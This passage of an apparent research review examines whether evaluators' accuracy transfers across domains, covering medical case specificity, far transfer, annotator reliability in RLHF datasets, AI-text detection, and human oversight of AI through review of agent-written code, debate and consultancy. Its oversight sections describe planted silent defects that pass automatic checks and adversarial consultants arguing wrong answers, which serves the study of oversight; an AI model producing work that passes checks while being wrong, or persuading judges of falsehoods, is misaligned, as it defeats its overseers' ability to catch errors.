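One case is therefore almost useless for ranking doctors, but 20 can be enough to rank them well. The formula doesn't show what happens when one set of cases is all cardiology and the other is all dermatology, because a doctor's skill in a specialty as a whole doesn't average out over cases from that specialty.

Gaps in knowledge don't fully explain case specificity either. In *How specific is case specificity?*, Norman, Bordage and colleagues (2006) analysed three Canadian examinations taken by 6,342 graduating medical students. Each examination had about 35 written cases, with one or more questions per case. The variance from students doing unexpectedly well or badly on particular questions was more than five times the variance from their doing so on whole cases. If knowledge of a case's subject were decisive,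 students who knew about pneumonia should have done well on all the questions about a pneumonia patient. Some of the variance on particular questions is chance, since each student answered each question only once.

In an experiment published in 1985, also by Norman and others, trainee doctors saw the same case twice, with a different actor playing the patient each time. Agreement between their diagnostic accuracy on the two occasions was only 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their medical knowledge can hardly have changed enough between the two actors to explain this.

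Doctors' performance may correlate much more strongly between whole areas of medicine than between single cases. In 2005 and 2006, 247 trainee general practitioners in Belgium answered 159 questions about the chest, the skin, the urogenital system, and the bones, joints and muscles. Applying the earlier variance formula to their results gives a correlation of about 0.04 between single questions from different areas, and about 0.8 between true scores in two whole areas. Their knowledge therefore looks much less narrow when each area is tested with enough questions.

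That correlation of 0.8 is probably higher than it would be for evaluators in general. The trainees had all studied all four areas, whereas a specialist may not have treated a rash for 20 years. They also answered every question in the same format on the same day, which tends to raise the correlation. In a clinical examination analysed by Mattick and colleagues in 2008, skills that carried over between stations accounted for only 13–16% of the variance in scores, while skills specific to a station accounted for 43–54%. But a station is closer to a single case than to an area of medicine, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

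Case specificity is therefore a strong reason to test evaluators on many cases, but only a weak reason to expect them to rank differently in every domain. The cases should also cover many topics. In the Belgian data, a 120-question test would have a generalizability coefficient of 0.66 if it covered two topics in each area and 0.77 if it covered fifteen.

### What training carries over

In 1901, the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed that learning transfers from one task to another to the extent that the tasks share elements. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, by Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, gives the example that studying analytic geometry should help with calculus because the subjects overlap, while studying Latin sentence structure should not. Transfer between similar tasks is called near transfer, and transfer between loosely related ones is called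 far transfer.

*Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) combined experiments in which children learned music or trained their working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much better the trained children did than two kinds of comparison group.

| Training and what the tests measured | Compared with children given no activity | Compared with children given another activity |
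|---|---|---|
| Memory training, other memory tasks (near) | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Memory training, reasoning and school subjects (far) | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Music, thinking skills and school subjects (far) | 0.25 | 0.03 |

The last column is the better test, because any new activity can raise children's expectations and excitement. Near transfer hardly changes between the columns, but far transfer falls almost to zero. Chess lessons seemed to produce a gain of 0.34, but the only chess study that gave the other children an alternative activity found 0.10. If evaluators' true accuracy has a standard deviation of 8 points, as in the earlier example, a near-transfer effect of 0.44 would raise accuracy by about 3.5 points, and a far-transfer effect of 0.05 would raise it by less than half a point.

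Sala and colleagues reached the same conclusion by combining many meta-analyses of both children and adults. Far transfer fell to zero once they accounted for placebo effects and publication bias. The benefit of music training is still disputed. *Near and far transfer* reanalysed the data from a later review by Sala and Gobet and found a significant benefit. According to the paper, the review had left out near-transfer results for some comparisons but not others.

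In *Working memory training in typically developing children*, Sala and Gobet also found that near transfer was greater when the memory tests were more similar to the training. Evaluators who learn to check medical citations should therefore improve most at checking other medical citations, somewhat at checking legal ones, and very little at checking Python code. This is only a prediction, because none of these experiments trained people to judge AI outputs.

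People who do best in one domain may also do best in another, even if training in the first does little to improve performance in the second. Chess players score about half a standard deviation above other people on tests of cognitive ability, although chess lessons do little to raise such scores. Sala and Gobet's explanation is that cleverer people are more likely to take up chess and do well at it. Similarly, someone who excels at judging medical answers may learn to judge legal ones faster than most people, even if medicine has taught them no law. The argument for narrow skill doesn't account for this possibility. It gives a laboratory good reason to doubt that medical training will help with legal answers, but someone's success in medicine may still indicate how quickly they would learn to judge them.

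### Forecasters and specialists

If domain knowledge were decisive, specialists should clearly beat generalists at forecasting in their own field. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review by a research consultancy, found few studies that tested this. In the best study it found, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. In an unpublished extension of another study, a crowd of forecasters had an advantage of about 3% over a crowd of experts.

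A more famous claim is that superforecasters beat US intelligence analysts by 30%. The review traced this claim to a comparison that had no superforecaster-only group. The 30% lead came from a formula that combined the forecasts of thousands of ordinary forecasters and a few dozen superforecasters. The formula gave more weight to people with good records and pushed the combined probability towards 0 or 1. When the forecasters and analysts each traded in prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, they performed about equally well. A simple average of the forecasters' predictions was notably less accurate than the analysts' market.

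The analysts may not even have been forecasting in their own fields. A reader of the review pointed out that an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble, perhaps as a break from work. Nobody outside the agencies can check, because much of the information about the analysts' market is classified.

Forecasting is also a poor test of the benefits of expertise. Kahneman and Klein describe long-term political events as almost unpredictable, and Tetlock's earlier research found that experts forecast them no better than untrained newspaper readers. Since there is hardly anything for specialists to know about such events, a tie with generalists is weak evidence against the value of expertise. Medical answers and computer programs are more regular, so specialists should have a larger advantage there. For forecasts about machine learning, technicalities and colleagues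 thought this might already be true, but put the chance at only 40%.

### Dietitians, psychologists and lay people

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, asked specialists and lay people to compare the same AI answers. They wrote 25 requests about diet and 25 about mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo answer each one. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer to each request in their own field. GPT-4 and ten lay people per field did the same.

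| Who agreed with whom | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists with one another | 75% | 72% |
| Specialists with GPT-4 | 64% | 60% |
| Lay people with GPT-4 | 80% | 80% |

The specialists agreed with GPT-4 only slightly more often than the 50% expected by chance. Their written reasons suggest why. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it gave someone a probable diagnosis based on a few vague symptoms. Dietitians objected to misleading statements about carbohydrates and to advice that downplayed the dangers of a ketogenic diet. GPT-4 often missed such problems and tended to treat a more detailed answer as a clearer one.

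The gap between specialists and lay people is less certain than it looks. All the rates of agreement with GPT-4 are multiples of 4%, which suggests that Szymanski and colleagues compared one group verdict per request with GPT-4's choice. If so, lay people agreed with GPT-4 on 20 of the 25 dietetics requests and specialists on 16, and the two groups differed by five requests in mental health. The paper reports a p-value below 0.0001, but differences this small could not produce a value that low.

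The study also had no ground truth, so it can't show whether lay people or specialists were more accurate. It doesn't report how often the two groups agreed with each other, and its other figures for dietetics are compatible with any rate from 44% to 84%. The specialists' agreement with one another does limit how accurate they could have been. If one answer in each pair was better, then whenever two specialists disagreed, one of them was wrong. Two specialists who disagreed 27% of the time must therefore have been wrong at least 13.5% of the time on average, so their average accuracy was at most 86.5%. It could be far lower if they made the same mistakes.

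Even so, the specialists' comments are useful evidence because they identify specific errors that someone could check. A stronger test would have both groups judge a mix of correct answers and answers with known errors. It should also use current models, because answers from GPT-3.5-turbo probably contained more mistakes that a careful lay person could notice.

### A cardiologist judging dermatology answers

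A specialist working just outside their specialty is an intermediate case. A cardiologist judging an answer about a rash can draw on knowing how to read a clinical trial, which doses are dangerous and which heart drugs cause skin reactions, but lacks a dermatologist's experience of thousands of rashes. Because the two specialties share some knowledge, the cardiologist should judge better than a lay person and worse than a dermatologist. How much better than a lay person depends on the kinds of errors in the answers.

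Suppose 50 of 100 AI answers about skin are wrong. Twenty contain a general medical error, such as a dangerous dose, and 30 contain an error that takes knowledge of skin disease to recognize. Each evaluator catches 80% of the errors they have the knowledge to find and 20% of the rest, and accepts 45 of the 50 good answers.

| Evaluator | General errors caught (of 20) | Skin errors caught (of 30) | Accuracy |
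|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist | 16 | 24 | 85% |
| Cardiologist | 16 | 6 | 67% |
| Lay person | 4 | 6 | 55% |

The cardiologist leads the lay person by 12 points. If a newer model made only five general errors and 45 skin errors, the dermatologist's accuracy would stay at 85%, but the cardiologist's would fall to 58%, only three points above the lay person's. A laboratory that had approved the cardiologist based on the older model's answers would not notice the change unless it tested the cardiologist again on the newer model's answers.

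Knowledge from a neighbouring specialty can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could recognise life-threatening infections before blood tests detected them. A few of the signs they used were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Someone trained on an adult ward might therefore reject a correct answer about a newborn, perhaps more firmly than a lay person would. Sala and colleagues cite research on chess players and doctors in which experts performed significantly worse even in another part of their own field.

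If a cardiologist's accuracy falls from 85% on heart questions to 67% on skin questions, their confidence should fall by 18 points to match, but there are reasons to expect a smaller drop. Benwell and colleagues found that confidence carried over between tasks better than sensitivity did. Kahneman and Klein argue that professionals become overconfident when skill at some tasks leads them, or others, to trust their judgement on neighbouring ones. None of this evidence comes from doctors rating AI answers, so the size of any gap between confidence and accuracy is unknown.

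Some professionals, such as weather forecasters and engineers, typically refuse to give opinions outside their area, which Kahneman and Klein attribute partly to clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. Letting evaluators decline an item would show whether the cardiologist is as cautious. But the best experts Klein describes recognise their limits partly by noticing when a case fits no familiar pattern. If an AI confidently misdiagnoses a rare skin disease as eczema, the cardiologist may see nothing unusual in the answer.

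## Individual differences among people who rate language-model outputs

The cardiologist in the last example could be scored for accuracy because every answer about skin was either right or wrong. Many ratings of language-model outputs have no correct answer to check against. If Ana prefers a short reply and Ben prefers a long one, neither is necessarily mistaken. It only makes sense to ask whether a person's accuracy carries over between domains when their ratings can be wrong.

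### When a rating can be wrong

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model using people's ratings of its responses. Coyne distinguishes three roles these ratings can play, which he calls extension, evidence and authority, and accuracy means something different in each.

In extension, annotators apply the developers' own judgement to cases the developers have no time to decide. In OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project, for example, the researchers wrote that they were aligning the model "to our preferences", and they screened applicants partly by whether they agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time. Accuracy here means choosing what the researchers would have chosen, so an annotator who knew more medicine than the researchers could be scored as less accurate when that knowledge led to a different choice.

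Ratings can also serve as evidence about a fact. In 2022, DeepMind asked annotators whether responses broke rules such as "Do not offer financial advice". Whether a response contains financial advice is largely a factual matter, so an annotator can get it wrong. The fact can also be what a community thinks. If annotators are asked whether most people would find a joke offensive, their answers could be checked against a survey, and someone who isn't offended could still answer correctly. But if developers ask each person in a representative sample whether they are offended, a person can be wrong only by misreporting their own reaction.

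Ratings that have authority count because of who gives them, like votes in a legislature. Coyne's example is jury learning, a 2022 method in which developers choose which groups, and in what proportions, make up the jury that decides whether a comment is toxic. A juror can be careless, but no outside standard exists for scoring the decision.

Instructions often leave annotators' role unclear. The InstructGPT researchers told annotators to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without saying whether to follow company policy, public opinion or their own views. Coyne suspects that such instructions explain some of the low agreement between annotators. They could also distort a study of whether accuracy carries over between domains. If an annotator follows company policy when rating medical answers but personal taste when rating political ones, their accuracy by the company's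 standard will be lower in politics even if they are just as skilled there.

### Scoring people by one another's ratings

Researchers can estimate how good each annotator is without an answer key if they assume that a right answer exists. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) did this with MultiPref, a public dataset in which 227 annotators, some of them domain experts, compared 10,461 pairs of responses. Each rating counted as a vote for response A, response B or a tie.

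The method is based on Dawid and Skene's model and alternates between two steps. It estimates how likely each of the three answers is to be the true one, giving more weight to annotators who currently look accurate. It then uses those probabilities to re-estimate how often each annotator votes for A, B or a tie when the true answer is A, and likewise for the other two. It repeats the steps until the estimates settle. An annotator's score is then:

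*score = ⅓ × (share right when A is better + share right when B is better + share right on ties)*

The scores in MultiPref averaged 0.646, and most were between 0.5 and 0.8. Ties make up a third of the score however rare they are, so this average doesn't mean that annotators were right 65% of the time. Someone who votes without reading anything would score about 0.33, and someone who always recognises the better response but never calls a tie would score at most 0.67. Two people who are equally good at telling responses apart can therefore get different scores because one calls ties more readily.

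Scores below 0.4 belonged mainly to annotators who had rated very few pairs. If someone has rated only six pairs, two of each kind, each mistake lowers their score by about 0.17. Chance should also give some of these annotators top scores, so the low scores may be partly due to how the score is calculated. An annotator who has never rated a true tie has no record from which to calculate that third of the score.

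Without ground truth, the scores measure agreement with a weighted consensus. The method, like scoring by majority vote, will probably lower the score of a doctor who notices a medical error that most annotators miss. It also has no term for how hard each comparison is, so annotators given difficult pairs may look worse than they are.

Huang and colleagues also analyzed HelpSteer2, another public dataset. It doesn't identify its annotators, so they treated each rating's position in the record as a separate annotator. Scores for the six positions ranged from 0.479 to 0.699. Different people may have filled the same position on different items, so this range can't show how much individuals differ.

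The researchers then used the scores to train small open models, giving more weight to comparisons on which high-scoring annotators agreed. On 32 of 36 benchmark results, these models did better than models trained on a simple vote. In one typical case, a model's win rate against an older GPT-4 model rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Dropping the comparisons that annotators felt least sure about was enough to raise it to 45.2%, about half of that gain.

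Better training results don't prove that the method found the best annotators. It classed 29% of the MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under a simple vote, and left the ties out of training. The models may have improved because they no longer learned from contested comparisons. They also improved on HelpSteer2, where the scores weren't linked to identifiable annotators.

### Do people agree with themselves?

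Another approach is to compare each person's ratings with one another, which avoids relying on the majority. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) did this with two public datasets. In PRISM, where people rated chatbots' replies, one person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Ratings this inconsistent carry little information about what the person values.

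In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. The researchers picked out three pairs that they considered equivalent apart from wording. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's two ratings were more than 30 points apart. The figure was 5% for a pair about the bank Goldman Sachs and 24% for a pair about overriding a nuclear reactor's controls. This gap may have causes other than domain. People gave the Goldman Sachs requests only about 6 points on average, which left little room for ratings to differ. They also rated one reactor request 15 points higher than the other on average, so they may have seen a real difference between the two.

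To compare more subjects, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the requests into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each person on each theme:

*inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of that person's ratings*

The random sets contain as many ratings as the theme does. A ratio near 1 means that a person's ratings within a theme, such as privacy requests, vary as much as a random selection of their ratings. A lower ratio means they vary less. Dividing by the person's own variance avoids penalizing people who use the whole scale.

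Ghafouri and colleagues treat a low ratio as a sign of more stable preferences, but requests on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. A rater who gives four self-harm requests 90 points each has a ratio of zero, while one who gives them 20, 40, 80 and 95 has a much higher ratio but may have judged each request more carefully.

This could also explain why people with below-median ratios rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than the rest. Giving high ratings to everything on a dangerous theme produces both a low ratio and a high average, so a developer who kept only the people with low ratios might be selecting for strictness. The researchers instead take the difference as evidence that inconsistent people are more permissive.

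We can use the study's statistical model to estimate roughly how far this kind of consistency carries over between themes. Across 97 people, the variance in the ratios was 0.036 between themes and 0.008 between people, with a residual of 0.026 that combines the evaluator-by-theme interaction with chance error. By the formula used earlier for test scores, people's ratios on two themes should correlate at about 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.026) = 0.24.

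Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency isn't a stable trait that developers could predict in advance. Age, education, politics and personality explained almost none of it, which supports their claim about prediction. But a correlation of 0.24 between single themes is compatible with a stable difference between people. Each person had ratios for about 23 themes, and an average over that many would have a generalizability coefficient of about 0.88. Both the correlation and the coefficient would be too high if the same requests counted under several themes, as the study's method allowed.

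### Agreement from one subject to another

Agreement between people also varies by subject. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026), 24 linguistics students marked which sentences in TED talks from eleven domains expressed an opinion or feeling. Chance-corrected agreement was above 0.5 in education, entertainment, politics and technology, and much lower in history and psychology.

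However, each student worked in only one domain, so the history talks may have been harder or the students assigned to them may have been less careful. The researchers acknowledge that the choice of students affected the results and mention differences in English ability, interest and fatigue.

Agreement among the students was again a poor guide to accuracy in the entertainment talks. They agreed with one another more than in almost any other domain, but their agreement with a trained linguist was among the lowest of any domain. The linguist marked only 40 sentences per domain, and other linguists might have marked some of them differently.

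Machine translation offers a much larger comparison. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, examined ratings for 70 language pairs, such as English to Thai, along with two public datasets. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

*α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)*

Researchers often require an alpha, which measures agreement between raters, of at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions. In the public dataset that covered several domains, nearly all combinations of language and domain fell below that threshold. Agreement also varied between domains, such as news and literature, within the same language pair.

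Part of this variation comes from the translations rather than the annotators. Suppose the squared difference between two annotators' scores for the same translation averages 100. If the squared difference between randomly paired scores averages 200, alpha is 0.5. If the translations vary more in quality and the average for random pairs is 1,000, alpha is 0.9, although the annotators differ by just as much.

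English to Egyptian Arabic translation had an alpha above 0.9 because about 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety, and annotators consistently gave them zero. The high alpha shows that annotators could recognise the wrong variety of Arabic, but much less about how well they would agree on the finer points of a correct Egyptian translation.

In the 70-pair dataset, two rounds of annotators rated every translation. For Hindi and Thai, the ratings from the two rounds hardly agreed, while a language model's ratings matched one round much better than the other. Almaghout and colleagues suspect problems in one of the rounds. Several people shared the work in each round, so readers can't tell from the published figures whether one careless annotator or a whole team was responsible, or whether the same people did better in other domains.

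### Recognising AI-written text

Evaluators might also become experts in how language models write, whatever the subject. This skill is easier to test than taste because researchers know whether a person or a model wrote each text.

Most people are poor at distinguishing AI-written text from human-written text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments with 4,600 participants in which accuracy was 50–52%, and reports that training raises accuracy only to about 55%. Knowing the subject doesn't help much either. In one study covered by *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human-written ones. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) cites research in which applied linguists could not reliably identify AI-written abstracts, and *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a similar failure among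 peer reviewers in human-computer interaction.

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), five annotators who often used chatbots for writing or editing judged whether each of 300 nonfiction articles was AI-written. Half were, and the annotators' majority vote was wrong on only one article. Four people who didn't use chatbots for writing judged the first 60 articles and were right about 53% of the time. They were nearly as confident as the frequent users, at 4.0 out of 5 compared with 4.4.

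Frequent use was not enough to make someone an expert. One of the four weak annotators used chatbots daily, though not for writing. The researchers found one of their experts in the first group they tested, then recruited ten more people who frequently used chatbots and had experience editing AI-written text. Only five passed a short test of difficult articles, and four of those then scored at least 90% on the remaining articles. The results therefore describe the best of these users rather than frequent users in general.

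The researchers tested the same five people on text from different models, including text altered to avoid detection. The table shows their accuracy, calculated from the published error rates. Each column covers 60 articles.

| Annotator | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-Pro | o1-Pro, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.7% | 100% | 100% | 95.0% | 83.3% |
| 2 | 98.3% | 75.0% | 88.3% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
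| 3 | 90.0% | 100% | 96.7% | 58.3% | 48.3% |
| 4 | 91.7% | 91.7% | 95.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 96.7% | 93.3% | 96.7% | 96.7% | 96.7% |

Annotator 2 was the best on GPT-4o and the worst on Claude. Annotator 3 made no mistakes on Claude but was close to chance on o1-Pro, a later OpenAI model. Across the five people, accuracy on GPT-4o correlated at −0.54 with accuracy on Claude, while accuracy on the two sets of o1-Pro articles correlated at 0.97. Five people are far too few for a reliable estimate, and annotator 3 has a large influence on the 0.97 figure. Selecting people for high scores on GPT-4o also left little variation in those scores, which makes the −0.54 figure even less reliable.

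The annotators' written explanations are more informative than the correlations. Annotator 2 relied heavily on words that ChatGPT overuses and didn't know which ones Claude overuses. Annotator 3 took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, but o1-Pro used both. Their expertise was partly knowledge of particular models, which can go out of date when a new model appears. These models all date from 2024, so even annotators 4 and 5 would need to be tested again on current ones.

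The skill seems to carry over better between subjects than between models. The articles covered science, travel, history and other topics, and the experts used clues that had little to do with the topic, such as stock phrases and quotations that all sound alike. But Russell and colleagues tested only short nonfiction articles and make no claim about scientific papers or social media posts.

A model's training can also remove the clues that text is AI-written. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers with graduate training in writing tended to dislike text that detection software flagged as AI-written, while other college-educated readers did not mind it. The software flagged 97% of the texts from models that had only received instructions and examples, but 3% of the texts from models trained further on books. For texts from the models trained on books,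 the dislike among readers with graduate writing training was also less closely tied to the software's scores.

Some people who seem good at detecting machine-written text may just be more inclined to suspect it. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, found that people who said they were familiar with fake news were more accurate at judging whether a person or a machine had written a news item, with a correlation of 0.35. But machines had written about 98% of the items, so anyone inclined to answer "machine" would do well even if they couldn't tell the two apart. The paper also reports a minimum of five judgements per person, which conflicts with its total of 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people, or about two each.

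Recognising AI-written text is also different from judging whether it is correct. Russell and colleagues' annotators seldom relied on factual errors to spot AI text. Someone who knows a model's style well may also learn where it tends to make mistakes, but these studies didn't test that.

### Which public data could answer the question?

None of these studies reports a cross-domain correlation in accuracy for people who rate language-model outputs. PluriHarms's estimate of 0.24 comes closest, but it measures how closely a person's ratings cluster, not whether those ratings are correct.

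Researchers could learn more from existing data, since MultiPref, PRISM and PluriHarms all record which person gave each rating. They could sort MultiPref's comparisons by subject and check whether the people who agree with the consensus on one subject also do so on another. To measure accuracy instead of agreement, they could select comparisons in which one response contains a checkable error, such as a wrong date or a program that fails its tests, and have specialists establish the right answer without seeing the votes. They would need to leave out questions of taste, and many annotators might have too few comparisons left in each subject.

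Russell and colleagues have released their annotations, which include ground truth and 300 judgements from each expert. Grouping the articles by subject would show whether each person's accuracy differs between subjects such as science and travel, but five people are too few for a useful correlation. Each annotator cost about $865, so repeating the study with 100 people and no entrance test would cost around $86,500.

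## Human judges of AI systems that know more than they do

Someone who can recognise a chatbot's style may still be unable to tell whether its answer is right. This becomes a serious problem once an AI system knows more than the people checking it. They can't compare its answer with their own, so they have to look for flaws and, if they find none, decide whether to trust it. Checking an answer this way may take a different skill from producing one. If so, how well evaluators do a task themselves would be a poor guide to how well they can oversee an AI doing it.

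### Finding the flaw in finished work

In one of the tasks that Dissanayake and colleagues gave to 36 programmers, an AI agent wrote code to add up members' charges. The code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them, but it passed the automatic checks. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal the error. A reviewer had to spot the mistake in the code or test a charge with an equal refund and notice that the total wasn't zero. Someone writing the code from scratch could get it right by subtracting the refund, without thinking of that test.

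Each programmer faced two silent defects like this one, which produced 71 usable attempts. The table shows how far the attempts got.

| Step reached | Attempts out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

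The programmers fixed two more defects without a targeted test. The largest drop was between the first two rows of the table. In 23 attempts, the programmers ran only general checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own work. Once they had evidence that revealed a defect, they usually understood it, so knowing what to test was the scarcer skill.

People who rated themselves more proficient in Python tended to be better at fixing silent defects. The correlation was 0.34, though with 36 people the true figure could be anywhere from about zero to 0.6. Even the advanced programmers missed 43% of the defects, so being able to do a task seems to help people find errors in it but doesn't ensure that they will.

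In the published counts, success on one defect was only weakly correlated with success on the other (0.11, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.23 to 0.43). Of the 35 people with two usable results, six fixed both defects, 16 fixed one and 13 fixed neither. If everyone had been equally skilled, about five would have fixed both.

One defect, like one medical case, is a very short test, and the defects differed greatly in difficulty. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund error, but only one of 12 fixed an error that merged back-to-back classes into one. If the correlation of 0.11 is right, the formula used earlier for medical cases implies that scores on two sets of 20 defects would correlate at about 0.71.

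The programmers usually didn't realize when they had missed the defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of those attempts. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on those where they failed, but some of the extra time may have gone into fixing the defect after they found it.

Their vigilance also seems to have faded quickly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the automatic checks had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This is weak evidence, because the second group had only six people. If the pattern is real, an evaluator's alertness depends partly on what they have just seen, and a test that includes obvious errors could make people look more careful than they will be at work.

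### Having another AI look for the flaw

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their judges. Each debater looks for flaws in the other's argument, and the judge only has to decide whether those flaws are real. The judge should therefore need less domain knowledge and more general judgement. Debate works only if true arguments tend to persuade judges more than false ones.

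In a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, judges were right more often after debates than after consultancies. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debates between language models on reading-comprehension questions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports that non-expert human judges reached an accuracy of up to 88% in that research. But *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that judges in the same research agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate. These results are averages over many judgements, so they don't show whether the same people judged well throughout.

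*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* compared 34 judges who held mainstream views about COVID-19 with 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The judges decided whether claims about COVID-19 were true, first on their own and then after three rounds of exchanges with AI advisers. In consultancy, the adviser was correct about half of the time.

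| Judge's prior beliefs | Sided with a consultant who was right | Sided with a consultant who was wrong | Accuracy after consultancy | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 86% | 71% | 56% | 71% |
| Sceptical | 82% | 53% | 64% | 69% |

The first two columns combine the study's separate results for consultants who agreed with the judge's first answer and those who disagreed. Sceptics sided with wrong consultants much less often than mainstream judges did, and with right consultants almost as often. Before the consultancies, sceptics were right 59% of the time and mainstream judges 63%, so the sceptics did not know more about the claims. Their advantage may have come from a general distrust of advisers, which could carry over to another subject, whereas knowledge about masks would not.

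However, the gap between the two groups after consultancy could be due to chance. In a model that accounted for each person judging several claims, mainstream judges' odds of being right were 0.70 times those of sceptics, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.42 to 1.10. The human judges also saw only claims about COVID-19, which the researchers had matched to the topics of the opening survey, and people who distrust official vaccine advice may trust a legal adviser as much as anyone else does.

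Judges in both groups did about equally well after debate, but part of this improvement may come from selection. All 68 people judged consultancies first. The researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, based on how thoughtfully they had engaged and how well they had explained their reasoning. First answers were similarly accurate in the two set-ups (61% and 63%), so the chosen judges probably didn't know much more about the claims than the full group. They may still have been better at weighing arguments, and they had already practised.

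### When accepting everything scores 75%

A consultant who is wrong half the time is useful in an experiment, because a judge who always agrees will score only 50%. In practice, an AI system chooses which answer to give, and it is usually right. A judge who accepts every answer is then as accurate as the system without judging anything. Accepting AI advice more often than its quality warrants is called overreliance.

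Recchia and colleagues studied this situation in two experiments. They told participants that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Each question had two possible answers and came from contract law, evidence law, medicine or Lojban, an invented language that almost nobody knows.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered one question from each domain, asked GPT-3.5 about it and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, still below the 75% GPT-3.5 scored when the researchers asked it the questions directly.

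Each person had exactly one question on which that direct answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 people (37.5%) got this question right. In 20 of these 72 cases, GPT-3.5 had switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, the person had gotten contradictory statements from the model, worked out the answer from several replies, or both. People therefore found the error by questioning the model in only about a fifth of the 192 cases. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions won't work on a model that is wrong but consistent.

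Half of the participants also read arguments for both answers before they began. They moved less towards the model's answer than the other participants did, and were more accurate when it was wrong. But their overall accuracy was not clearly better, at 73% compared with 69%.

Participants also took several reasoning tests. Accuracy on the four questions correlated at 0.25 with numeracy and at 0.15 with skill at syllogisms, but had no detectable link with performance on a set of trick questions or a difficult spatial puzzle. The numeracy correlation is close to the one between intelligence and forecasting accuracy, and it is high for a four-question test, on which luck accounts for most of the differences between people. It could mean that some general ability helps people judge AI answers in any domain. But it could also reflect effort, since people who were not trying would do badly on both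 tests, and numeracy no longer predicted accuracy in the study's fuller statistical models.

Samuel Bowman and colleagues got a more hopeful result in a 2022 experiment, in which people who consulted a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right. Some of the gain could have come from people giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's. This strategy requires domain knowledge and an awareness of its limits, but no skill at finding errors. It would also help less as models come to know nearly everything their users do.

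### How AI advice hides differences between people

In the second, much longer experiment, 106 freelancers answered the same 48 questions over several weeks, with surgery as the medical topic. For each question, they saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes checking the answer online. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Half the freelancers also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4. Ten other people answered the questions using web searches alone.

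| What people saw | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer | 74% | 4 points |
| GPT-4's answer and its research list | 73% | 6 points |
| Neither (10 people) | 73% | 12 points |

The averages are almost the same, but the spread in accuracy between people differs. If everyone who saw GPT-4's answer had a 90% chance of being right when GPT-4 was right and a 25% chance when it was wrong, they would average 74%, and luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 5 points. Their actual accuracy varied about that much, as it would if they were equally skilled.

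The scores of the ten people who worked without GPT-4's answer varied more than luck alone can explain, since luck would produce a standard deviation of at most 6.4 points on 48 questions. The two best scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answer, and the two worst scored 50% and 58%. With only ten people, the estimate of the standard deviation is rough (95% confidence interval of about 8 to 22 points), and the researchers did not assign people to this group at random.

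If the groups were otherwise similar, seeing the AI's answer brought the accuracy of both good and bad evaluators closer to the AI's. A laboratory that tested evaluators while showing them the AI's answer would find almost no difference between them and might conclude that it doesn't matter whom it hires. The differences would reappear on work where the AI's answers were less reliable or where people had to form their own view first.

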